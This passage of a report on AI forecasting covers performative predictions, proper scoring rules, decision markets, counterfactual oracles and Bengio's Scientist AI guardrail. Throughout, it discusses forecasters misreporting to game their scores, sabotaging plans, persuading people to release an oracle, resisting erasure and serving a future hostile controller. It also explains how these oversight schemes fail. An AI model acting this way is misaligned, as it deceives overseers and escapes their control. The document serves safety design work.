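Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied how common and how large this distortion is in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They considered an expert, human or AI, who knows how each possible forecast would change the outcome and picks the forecast with the best expected score. They proved that if the link between forecast and outcome is smooth and otherwise fairly random, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest.

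They also proved that, under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the true probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from 50%. At the port, each extra percentage point of forecast lowers the true probability by 0.4 points, and the best report is 33.3%, which is 16.7 points below 50%. The limit is therefore 0.4 times 16.7, or 6.7 points, which is exactly the gap between the report and the true probability of 26.7%.

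A simulation with five possible outcomes drew the forecast's influence at random and produced results from 948 runs. The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true sets of probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another would produce about the same error. The error exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of runs. These figures show that large errors don't require contrived examples, but they are little guide to the error in a real guardian system, where nobody knows how strongly forecasts would affect events.

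For rare dangers, the choice of scoring rule strongly affects how much a forecaster gains by exaggerating and how far it should go. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of r lowers this to 0.02 − 0.02r. The honest forecast is just under 2%. The report that scores best on average is 2.9% under the Brier score but only 2.1% under the logarithmic score, which penalises overstating small probabilities more heavily. Exaggerating improves the score very little under either rule, so a forecaster that hadn't been optimised very hard might never learn to do it.

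For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the distortion as small as people like, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained this way might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small. A board that asks for the chances of at least ten thousand, one million and one hundred million deaths has this problem, because a forecast about one death toll can affect the others.

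A warning can also increase the danger, for example by persuading a rival to strike first. Several forecasts may then be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. An honest forecaster trying to minimise this score would therefore prefer 10% or 90% to 60%, but would have no preference between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explores having an AI give a set of answers instead of choosing one, though it notes that such forecasts are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule.

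The distortion depends on the forecaster taking its own influence into account. It could instead treat the current danger as fixed, report it, see how people react and report again. At the port its forecasts would be 40%, 24%, 30.4%, 27.8% and 28.9%, eventually settling at the honest 28.6%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. But the early forecasts would be wrong, and where a trigger leaves no honest forecast, the reports would never settle. The forecaster would report 12%, the guardian would act, the forecaster would report 3%, the guardian would stop, and the cycle would repeat.

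### Flat fees and audits

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* tests another remedy, auditing the forecaster and fining it for a false report. The paper assumes that the expected fine grows with the gap between the report and the probability before the report. In one of its models, the true probability then moves part of the way towards the report.

Suppose an event starts with a 20% chance and its probability moves halfway towards whatever the forecaster reports. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score gains by reporting less than 20%, because this makes the event less likely and therefore more predictable. With a modest penalty for misreporting, its best report is 5%. With a penalty ten times as large, its best report is 18.5%, and no finite penalty raises it to 20%. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the forecaster gains from a small lie unless the true probability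 is 0%, 50% or 100%.

The paper proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, and fining it for dishonest reports. The forecaster then gains nothing by making events predictable, and it reports honestly to avoid the fine. The Gujarat auditors worked under a similar arrangement, but nobody can check a probability by measuring it again, and anyone who already knew the probability wouldn't need the forecaster. The paper acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it's unclear how to fine an AI.

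Boeken and colleagues keep the accuracy score but subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the event was. At the port, this would leave only the squared error, which is zero for the honest forecast. To make the estimate, people need to see at least two outcomes for each action they take. That would be possible for break-ins at a hundred similar laboratories, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

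### Forecasting for a policymaker

Economists have studied a closely related problem, because central banks use inflation forecasts to set interest rates, and interest rates affect inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows that a forecaster whose only aim is accuracy can rationally make biased forecasts if it doesn't know how strongly a policymaker will react.

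Their model works for numbers as well as probabilities. Suppose ten cyberattacks will succeed next month unless the government acts. The government will either do nothing or prevent as many attacks as the forecaster predicts, with equal probability. If the forecast is f, the final count will be either 10 or 10 − f. The unbiased forecast is 6.7, since the count will then be 10 or 3.3, which averages 6.7. But a forecaster that minimizes average squared error will predict 6. The count will then be 10 or 4, which averages 7, so the forecast will be too low by 1 on average. The lower forecast has a smaller squared error despite this bias because it causes a smaller reaction, which makes the final count vary less.

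The forecaster exaggerated at the port but understates here, so a guardian's designers can't correct for feedback by always adjusting forecasts in the same direction. They can reduce the problem by making the guardian's response more predictable, since the bias in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model disappears when the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react. Publishing the guardian's trigger would make its response more predictable, but the forecaster would then know which number to report to set the guardian off.

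The Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts fit this account. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu found that forecasts made a year ahead were biased for long periods, and the direction of the bias changed several times between the 1970s and the 2010s. They don't claim that feedback is the only explanation, but a biased record doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is incompetent or has a stake in the result.

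A successful guardian may also give its forecaster less reason to gather evidence. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models a forecaster that decides how much information to gather before predicting something a policymaker can influence. If a perfectly informed central bank always brings inflation to 2%, the forecaster can predict 2% without learning anything about the economy. More generally, a forecaster has less reason to gather evidence when the events it predicts can be prevented by a well-informed and effective policymaker.

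For example, suppose half of all weeks carry a 2% risk of a serious attack and the other half carry a 12% risk. If nobody intervenes, a forecaster that can tell them apart improves its expected Brier score by 0.0025 compared with one that always says 7%. If the guardian blocks 95% of attacks, the risks fall to 0.1% and 0.6%, and that improvement becomes 400 times smaller, so the forecaster would score almost as well by reporting 0.35% every week.

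Nieto-Barthaburu's policymaker acts on its own information instead of the forecast. A guardian that needs a high forecast before it can act would stop fewer attacks if the forecaster became careless, which would give the forecaster some reason to keep looking for threats. But carelessness remains a danger when the guardian has standing permission to block ordinary attacks and relies on the forecaster only for extraordinary ones.

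### Asking about each possible action

If people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome, designers could hide the forecast so nobody reacts to it, as with a counterfactual oracle, or ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction, as in the earlier power-grid example. The forecasts in that example, 3% if the guardian disconnects the grid and 12% if it only monitors, can both be right whatever people do after reading them.

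Boeken and colleagues prove that this makes an honest forecast possible again, provided the forecast can affect the event only through the listed actions. A published warning about the grid might also lead engineers to change their passwords or attackers to strike sooner. The board would have to include those reactions in the conditions or accept that some feedback remains.

But when people use these forecasts to choose an action, the forecaster can gain by lying about the actions people reject. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats. For a guardian AI, the example might involve two plans for containing an engineered virus, plan A with a 50% chance of working and plan B with a 25% chance. People will choose whichever plan has the better forecast, and they reward the forecaster by the logarithmic score.

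If the forecaster is honest, people choose plan A. Its expected score is then

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If it falsely gives plan A only a 20% chance and reports 25% for plan B, people choose plan B. Its expected score is now

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

This score is better because it is closer to zero. The forecaster's prediction for plan B is perfectly accurate, and nobody will ever test its lie about plan A. The forecaster has halved the chance of containing the virus because failure is easier to predict.

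Othman and Sandholm proved that if people always take the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster can guarantee that they choose the best action and get an honest forecast for it. A symmetric rule scores only accuracy, without favouring some outcomes over others.

People could use an asymmetric rule that rewards the forecaster more when things go well. Boeken and colleagues show how to combine such a reward with a small one for accuracy, so that the forecaster recommends the best action and correctly reports that action's chances of success. But people would first have to put a value on every outcome, including any harm the guardian itself might do, and they would give the forecaster a stake in how events turn out.

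### Choosing actions at random

People can also make every forecast testable by choosing the action partly at random. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how to do this for decision markets, in which traders bet on what will happen under each possible action. A decision maker uses the prices to choose an action and cancels the bets on the actions not taken.

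Ordinary decision markets have a weakness like the one Othman and Sandholm found. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who wants to hire one of two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. A trader who thinks the true chances are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the first developer's price, and only if the manager hires that developer. So the trader has a reason to push the second developer's price below 70%.

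Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the decision maker gives every action some chance of selection and then divides the score for the selected action by that chance. If the guardian has a 1% chance of using plan B and does use it, the score for plan B is multiplied by 100. This weighting exactly offsets how rarely unlikely actions are selected, so on average the forecaster receives the sum of its scores for all the plans, whatever their chances of selection. In the virus example, lying about plan A now worsens the expected score by 0.22, even if the lie makes plan B far more likely.

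But Chen and colleagues also prove that a strictly proper decision market must give every action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. A guardian might have to disconnect a country's power grid because a lottery selected that action, or ignore a pandemic that it could stop. People can make these chances tiny, but the possible payments then become enormous. If an action with a one-in-a-million chance is selected, the payment for a forecast about it is multiplied by a million. People may also refuse to carry out a disastrous action when the lottery selects it, and a forecaster that expects them to refuse has no reason to forecast that action's effects honestly.

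*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences of each action, so that people don't have to choose actions at random. For a guardian, this would require finding a stand-in that people could observe without letting the predicted catastrophe happen.

### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson avoids the lottery by using at least two forecasters and paying each for being more accurate than the others. Forecaster i receives

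Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − the average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters.

Here pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the action that people take, and s is a strictly proper score, such as the logarithmic score, calculated after the event. With two forecasters, the competition is zero-sum, so neither gains by persuading people to choose a more predictable action. If two honest forecasters both expect s to be −0.69 under plan A and −0.56 under plan B, each receives zero under either plan.

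People take the most hopeful forecast for each action and choose the action that looks best. Suppose the first forecaster dishonestly gives plan A a 20% chance of success and the second honestly gives it 50%. People use the second forecast and choose plan A. The first forecaster's expected ordinary score is −0.92 and the second's is −0.69, so the first loses 0.22 on average and the second gains the same amount.

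Hudson's proof generalises this. In equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report, each one's expected score is zero. If a forecaster understates the best action's chances, a rival can report them accurately, get people to choose that action and earn a positive score. If a forecaster overstates a bad action's chances and people choose it, a rival can earn a positive score by reporting them accurately, without changing the decision, so neither kind of misreport can persist in equilibrium. Hudson also proves that every symmetric scoring rule that achieves this is zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get honest forecasts of this kind by accident.

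If the board's descriptions of the actions are too vague, a forecast could still influence details that they leave out. The board could add those details, but the list would become very long. Hudson shows that people can search a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half, so a thousand actions would need only about ten comparisons.

The proof's main weakness is that it assumes all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Designers would want several forecasters partly because they might know different things, and Hudson leaves that case open. If the forecasters share a mistake, they all score zero and none has a reason to correct it. The proof also assumes they compete, although real systems might find ways to coordinate.

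Relying on the most hopeful forecast may be hard to accept when the stakes are high. If one forecaster gives a plan a 90% chance of working and another gives it 10%, few people would want to ignore the second. Hudson shows that, with two forecasters, people can use the average instead if their preferences satisfy a standard condition of decision theory. With three or more, the average works only under further conditions, because one honest forecaster may not outweigh several who understate the best plan's chances.

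Competition also doesn't protect against a forecaster that can affect events in other ways. In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader asked whether rivals might try to make the world more chaotic. Hudson answered that this would hurt all their scores equally and cancel out. But when forecasters disagree, one may gain by making its own prediction come true. If the first says that plan A has a 20% chance of containing the virus and the second says 50%, the first scores 0.47 if the plan fails and -0.92 if it works, so it would benefit from sabotaging the plan. A guardian's forecasters should therefore have no way to affect the world except through their forecasts.

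Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Neural networks predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose whichever action looked best. Hudson deliberately used training that rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the actions that the decision maker chose but much less accurate about the rest, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy rose for all the actions and the results continued to improve. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. When the rival forecasts came from slightly different versions of the network, competition removed the manipulation faster than training on events that the forecasts couldn't affect. It's encouraging that the method works in practice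 as well as in theory, but the rivals were versions of a single network in a tiny artificial world.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends joint scoring to directing a decision maker's attention. This could help a board that can't read forecasts for every detail of every plan.

Even if joint scoring works perfectly, it gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about actions that people don't take. This matters for a guardian because its trigger may depend on the forecast of what will happen if it only monitors. Once the guardian acts, nobody can score that forecast. Hudson shows that people can strengthen the incentive by choosing at random among the actions they are willing to take. They could sometimes leave a minor cyberattack alone to test the forecast, but they would be very unlikely to do the same with an engineered pandemic.

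## Counterfactual oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The design relies on the fact that a warning can't change an event if nobody reads it.

The design works as follows:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, F. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack on a port succeeds, F is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
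2. The oracle gives its answer, o, and the system seals it.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure, E, occurs.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system switches it off. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, looks it up in a source that people named in advance, and scores the oracle.

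The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule, here one in which higher scores are better. The answer affects the reward only when I_E is 1. In those cases nobody has read o, so it can't have changed F. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value,

𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E] for every answer o.

This restores the condition that proper scoring rules require, so the oracle's best answer is 𝔼[F | E], the expected outcome if nobody reads the answer. For a yes-or-no question, this expectation is a probability.

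Armstrong and O'Rorke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Giving that answer earns the oracle nothing, because it has already received a reward of zero by the time anyone reads it. This relies on the oracle caring only about its reward for the current question and having no influence over the draw that decides whether its answer is erased. With a penalty such as the Brier score, the oracle loses something only when its answer is erased, so it would gain by preventing erasures.

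Unlike the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues studied, erasure doesn't need a list of every way people might react.

### 40% before the warning and 24% after it

At the port in the last section, publishing a forecast of r lowered the chance of a successful attack from 40% to 0.4 − 0.4r. Suppose the draw erases 5% of forecasts. In those cases the chance stays at 40% whatever the oracle reports. Reporting 40% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, and reporting 33.3%, which was the best choice for an ordinary forecaster, gives a slightly worse 0.2444. So the oracle reports 40%. The other 95% of the time, people read the forecast and take precautions, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 24%.

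As with the power grid, people deciding whether to act need to know the risk of an attack if they don't, which is 40%. But a hospital planning its staffing for after the warning should use 24%. An auditor who checked only the forecasts that people had read would find that attacks followed 24% of the "40%" warnings, and might accuse the oracle of exaggerating the threat. A fair test of the oracle's calibration would use only the erased forecasts, which nobody read.

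*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who asks a question knows they will read the answer. It proposes that the oracle report a range that stays correct after people have read it. For the port, this range is 24% to 40%, assuming that people react to a range much as they would to some number inside it. Whichever number in the range they react to, the danger ends up between 24% and 30.4%, and if they hear nothing it is 40%. When a warning lowers the danger, the top of the range is the counterfactual oracle's answer, so a trigger that uses only the top would respond the same way to both designs. The range is more useful to the hospital. A fixed rule determines the range, so the oracle has no choice to make in cases like the bank run.

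An oracle's predictions can also show how much its forecasts affect events. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests comparing the oracle's prediction when it assumes its forecast will be erased with its prediction when it doesn't. At the port, the first would be 40% and the second would be 28.6%, the self-consistent forecast. The second prediction is exposed to all the feedback problems that erasure avoids, so it would be safer to compare actual outcomes after erased forecasts with those after published ones. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) argues that a record of forecasts and outcomes can't show by itself whether forecasts change events, and that someone has to intervene. Random erasure is one such intervention, but it would take about 130 erased and 130 published forecasts for similar ports to distinguish 40% from 24% reliably.

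### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased episodes, the companies' profits were the whole numbers from 25 down to 0. When investors and customers could see the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and its published forecast was 6, it made 7.8.

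The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the published ones, because it was predicting what would have happened without publication. The formula implies that each published profit ends up 30% above a perfect counterfactual forecast, which makes the average squared error about 19. To predict the profit of the company above correctly after publication, the network would have had to forecast 10.5.

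The experiment shows that the training rule works as the algebra implies. It is very weak evidence about safety, because the network only had to learn 26 numbers and could not plan an escape or manipulate anyone.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can hardly talk anyone into releasing it. People read the answer and act on it before scoring the oracle, so no warning goes unread. A guardian's designers could give such an oracle a list of sites, send inspectors to the one it picks, and reward it according to the severity of the threat they find.

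An oracle's answers can change the events it predicts, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely. They also warn against splitting a long answer between several oracles. If people think that any five-bit message is safe and ask two oracles for five bits each, the two halves could form a dangerous ten-bit message.

A danger forecast can be given as one of the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100%, which takes less than seven bits. Designers can therefore restrict a counterfactual oracle to a short list of answers while losing almost no useful information. The restriction limits what the oracle can communicate to people, and erasure removes its reason to distort the number.

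### Warnings that nobody reads

The most obvious drawback of erasure is that some true warnings go unread. Each erasure at the port leaves the danger at 40% when a warning would have cut it to 24%. If the draw erases 5% of forecasts, this adds 0.8 percentage points to the average danger. That might be acceptable for a port, but few governments would accept a 5% chance of erasing a correct warning of a pandemic that could kill a million people.

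Designers could erase forecasts about grave dangers much less often, but the oracle would then have less to learn from, because it learns only from erased forecasts. Suppose people ask it 100 questions a week about attacks that each have a 2% chance of succeeding. At a 5% erasure rate, it gets 260 scores a year, about five of them from successful attacks. At a rate of one in 10,000, it gets about one score every two years. Designers could multiply each rare score by 10,000, much as Chen and colleagues' decision markets multiply payments for unlikely actions. This would preserve the incentive to be accurate but give the oracle no more information.

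Developers could use fewer erasures by training the oracle on historical data first and using erasures only to keep it up to date. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that erasures also prevent the oracle from behaving well only on the questions that are scored, because those questions are drawn at random after it has answered. An oracle that does well on erased questions should therefore do equally well on the rest. But this guarantee is statistical. If the oracle went badly wrong on one question in a thousand, scoring 260 questions a year would catch an error about once every four years, and a single bad forecast from a guardian could cause serious harm.

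People also have to leave the answer erased. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that operators will want answers to all their questions and may ask an erased question again in different words. The oracle would then learn from cases where people had in effect read its forecast. Under the rules of *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a competition for good questions to put to an oracle, nobody may ask any oracle about next month's share price for a month after a forecast of it is erased. Similarly, after an erased forecast about next year's pandemics, officials would have to wait a year, knowing that the answer might have been alarming.

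### Warnings from other sources

Erasing one oracle's answer leaves every other source of warnings in place. Suppose that whenever the draw erases the first oracle's forecast for the port, the authorities consult a second oracle, which forecasts 40%. They take precautions, the danger falls to 24%, and the first oracle learns to report 24%. That figure is correct for cases where people don't read the first oracle's answer, but a guardian's trigger needs the danger when nobody responds, which is still 40%.

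If both oracles work this way and each has its own random draw, each reports 40% minus 0.4 times the other's forecast. The only solution is for both to report 28.6%, the self-consistent forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid. This happens even if the oracles make no deal. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies whose oracles both predict semiconductor prices.

Designers can fix this for oracles they control by using one draw to erase all the oracles' answers at once, but they can't erase forecasts from foreign governments or newspapers. Information can also leak between questions. If people read the oracle's warning about one port, they may guess its erased answer about a nearby port. The board would have to group related questions and erase their answers together, so people would lose more answers with each erasure.

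### No score after a catastrophe

Designers of a guardian AI have a special reason to worry about step 5, in which the automatic system scores the answer. An entrant in *Contest* suggested asking an oracle to predict crimes so that people could prevent them, but noted that the oracle could not predict any crime that stopped its answer from being scored. The entrant also warned that an oracle asked to predict disasters might give people a false sense of security.

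Suppose an attack has a 12% chance of succeeding, and half of all successful attacks also destroy the scoring system. Out of 100 erased forecasts, 88 are followed by no successful attack, six by an attack that the system records, and six by an attack that leaves the forecast unscored. An oracle that learns only from scored cases would learn from six attacks in 94 cases and report a 6.4% chance. If 90% of successful attacks destroy the scoring system, it learns to report 1.3%, and if all of them do, it learns to report zero. A design meant to prevent threat inflation would therefore understate the worst threats most.

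Scoring the oracle from a distant site would help with attacks on a single building or city, but not with a catastrophe that ends all record-keeping. One participant in the contest proposed treating every erased forecast at first as though an attack had succeeded, and correcting the score later if it hadn't. This works for an oracle that calculates its expected score, though it would slightly exaggerate the risk because ordinary breakdowns would also count as attacks. If breakdowns happened 3% of the time, it would report 15%. The proposal doesn't help an oracle that learns by trial and error. Another participant replied that the only oracles still running would be the ones whose scores people were able to correct, so these oracles would still learn not to predict successful attacks.

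The two participants found one useful signal in the oracle's predictions of failed attacks. The oracle can learn to make these predictions if some attacks fail, and people can treat them as warnings. They would have to remember that an attack's chance of success might be much higher than it appears from the record.

Another suggestion from the same discussion is to vary the defences at random during erasures and ask the oracle which level was chosen. Suppose a coin toss chooses light or heavy defences. An attack has a 12% chance of succeeding and destroying the scoring system under light defences, and a 3% chance under heavy ones. Out of 1,000 erasures, 500 have light defences, of which 440 are scored, and 500 have heavy defences, of which 485 are scored. The oracle's best forecast for light defences is therefore 440 out of the 925 scored erasures, or 47.6%. The gap between this and 50% is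 evidence of the attacks that left no score.

This method is ingenious but would be hard to use. The difference shows only how much the heavier defences help. If attacks had a 12% chance of succeeding under both light and heavy defences, the oracle would report 50% and people would see no sign of danger. To detect the difference from experience alone, the oracle would need about 3,300 scores, and people would suffer about 270 successful attacks in the meantime. So the method suits only an oracle that can already work out the danger from other evidence, and even then people must sometimes leave their defences light because of a coin toss.

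A more practical fix is to score the oracle on something that happens before the catastrophe. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles used them to speed up difficult human work by predicting its results. For a guardian, each erasure could start a month-long investigation by experts, and the automatic system could score the oracle on how well it predicted their estimate of the danger. The score would arrive within a month even if a catastrophe followed later, and people could then act on the experts' findings. However, the oracle's forecast would come a month sooner than the experts' estimate without being more accurate. If the experts would put the danger at 2% when it is really 12%, the oracle would get its best score by predicting 2%.

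An enemy could also take over the scoring system instead of destroying it. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an oracle that foresees a hostile AI or government gaining control of its rewards, and gives answers that help this future controller. An AI planning an attack could give the best scores to forecasts of zero. Experts who finished their work before the attack would also protect against this, if the score was final.

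### Which world the oracle predicts

The discussion so far relies on the oracle following its reward formula and predicting the erased world. But developers train an AI on examples rather than installing a formula in it, and several habits may fit the examples equally well. Rubi and Johannes apply this argument to an oracle trained on historical records, in which its forecasts never affected the outcome. Developers can't tell from these records whether the oracle will go on to predict the real world, a world in which nobody reads its answer, or a world with some other oracle in its place.

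For the port, the oracle's report would depend on what it had learned to predict:

| What the oracle predicts | Report |
|---|---|
| The danger if nobody reads any forecast | 40% |
| The danger if a simple program that always says 10% replaces the oracle | 36% |
| The real danger after people read the report, with the report chosen for the best Brier score | 33.3% |
| The real danger after people read the report, stated honestly | 28.6% |
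| The danger if people read a second oracle's forecast of 40% instead | 24% |

All five versions would have the same record on historical data, so testing them on more of it wouldn't distinguish them. Their differences would appear only once people began to act on the forecasts.

If nobody else warns the port, training with real erasures favors the oracle that predicts 40%, because it scores better than the others. But we can't tell from the erasures why it predicts 40%. It might aim only for a good score on the current question, or it might also aim for good future scores and be willing to skew an answer to get easier questions later. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training may well produce the first kind of oracle, but say that nobody can guarantee or check this with current methods.

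They also argue that the safest version would predict a world in which oracles can't exist, since no other oracle could then supply the missing warning. Nobody knows how to train this version, because developers can hide an answer at random but can't observe a world without oracles. Its forecasts might also be of little use to a guardian, because the chance that a dangerous AI escapes is zero in a world where nobody can build advanced AI.

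*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to ask an AI predictor how likely an event would be if its output were immediately deleted. Nothing is actually deleted, so people lose no warnings. But the paper acknowledges that the answer may be meaningless if the assumption contradicts what the AI has learned. The probability of the event given a deletion is the probability of both divided by the probability of a deletion. If the AI is certain that people always read its output, this is zero divided by zero, so no answer is more correct than another. Occasionally deleting the output for real would solve this problem, even if deletions were too rare to teach the AI much.

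The paper also suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm. This might stop a dangerous answer from reaching people, but the second copy would probably share the first one's misunderstanding of the question. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take some inspiration from earlier work on cutting an oracle off from the effects of its answers, but they try to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences about those effects.

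## Training an AI predictor that has no stake in events

Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's design for a predictor with no stake in the events it forecasts. Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it. LawZero models the predictor on an ideal scientist who wants to understand the world but has no preference about how events turn out.

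A predictor like this would make a good forecaster for a guardian AI, because it would gain nothing from a high estimate or from steering events. It's the most developed design of its kind, but nobody has published a test of a working version. The case for it consists of proofs, informal arguments and one small simulation of a related method.

### Claims and facts

Today's language models first learn to predict what people would write. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues worry that this teaches the models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that later training on human ratings teaches them to please people. The proposed Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true.

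Before training, a program would label direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It would label nearly everything else as a claim that a named source made on a certain date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The predictor learns that the company said so, and has to work out separately whether the product is safe.

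Training requires the predictor to consider each claim's truth as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor true facts over other explanations, because a single fact can explain what many people said in many places. They present this as an assumption that experiments would have to check.

The sorting would be useful for a guardian, whose warnings would count as claims. Suppose the predictor estimates a 2% chance that a laboratory is making weapons, and the guardian then warns that it is. If the guardian gives this warning about 90% of real weapons laboratories and 30% of harmless ones, the estimate should rise to 5.8%. If it gives the warning about every laboratory, the estimate should stay at 2%. A guardian that had been truthful for years could still use its reputation to make one large lie believable. Designers would also have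 to treat readings from any sensor the guardian controls as claims, since it could fake them.

### The Bayesian target

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior belief and updating it on all the evidence, as in the earlier example of the six clues about a laboratory. For a question y in a context x, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

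where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n observations. The predictor's own estimate is Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues call Q honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the limits of the model and its computing power. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network would approximate it. The network can answer at once, or it can work more slowly with a second component, the Explainer, which generates statements that might be relevant to the question. For example, the Explainer might generate the statement that a laboratory has ventilation built for dangerous viruses. If the predictor assigns this a 30% probability, and puts the danger at 5% if it's true and 0.7% if it isn't, the weighted average is about 2%. People can read the statements and see which of them raised the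 estimate.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on what a model's deployed predictions bring about. Developers fix the dataset before training starts, and the predictor's score depends only on how well it approximates the posterior for that dataset. Developers also can't choose between saved versions by checking which one forecast best after deployment, because that could select a version that made its own forecasts come true. They can add the outcomes of past forecasts to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations.

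A guardian's overseers would find this rule hard to follow. If they replace a forecaster after a run of bad forecasts, which seems like basic accountability, they are selecting forecasters by what happened after people used their answers. They would have to judge a new version on records that its own forecasts couldn't have influenced.

The predictor can still forecast the consequences of an action, such as publishing a forecast. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would remain correct after people read it, such as 28.6% at the port. If several forecasts would remain correct, as in the bank-run example, the scaffold chooses among them using a written rule that people can inspect.

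Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider every way of relabelling future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way.

They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. The chance that it moves right is whatever the predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct. A predictor whose goal was to get the marker to +10 could steer it there without losing accuracy, by forecasting 75% when the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% when it was to the right.

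Swapping left and right leaves the rules of this game unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give the same chance of moving right from +3 as of moving left from −3. Herding the marker to +10 breaks this condition, because it requires a 75% chance of moving right from both places. But herding it to 0 is allowed, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They also acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to check from a system's answers.

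### Blocking harmful actions

The predictor takes no action. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. The scaffold can check another AI's proposed action in the same way. This use of the predictor is called a guardrail. In Lu and Bengio's example, an AI proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness.

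Bengio and colleagues measure the added danger in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the probability of harm is p₀ when the scaffold withholds the answer and p₁ when it releases it, the scaffold withholds the answer if

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where people choose the limit α. A rise from 2% to 12% adds 1.90, so a limit of 1 would block it. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.30 and would also be blocked. But a rise from 40% to 50% adds only 0.41 and would be allowed, even though it adds as many percentage points as the rise from 2% to 12%. A guardian's designers would probably want a second limit, in percentage points.

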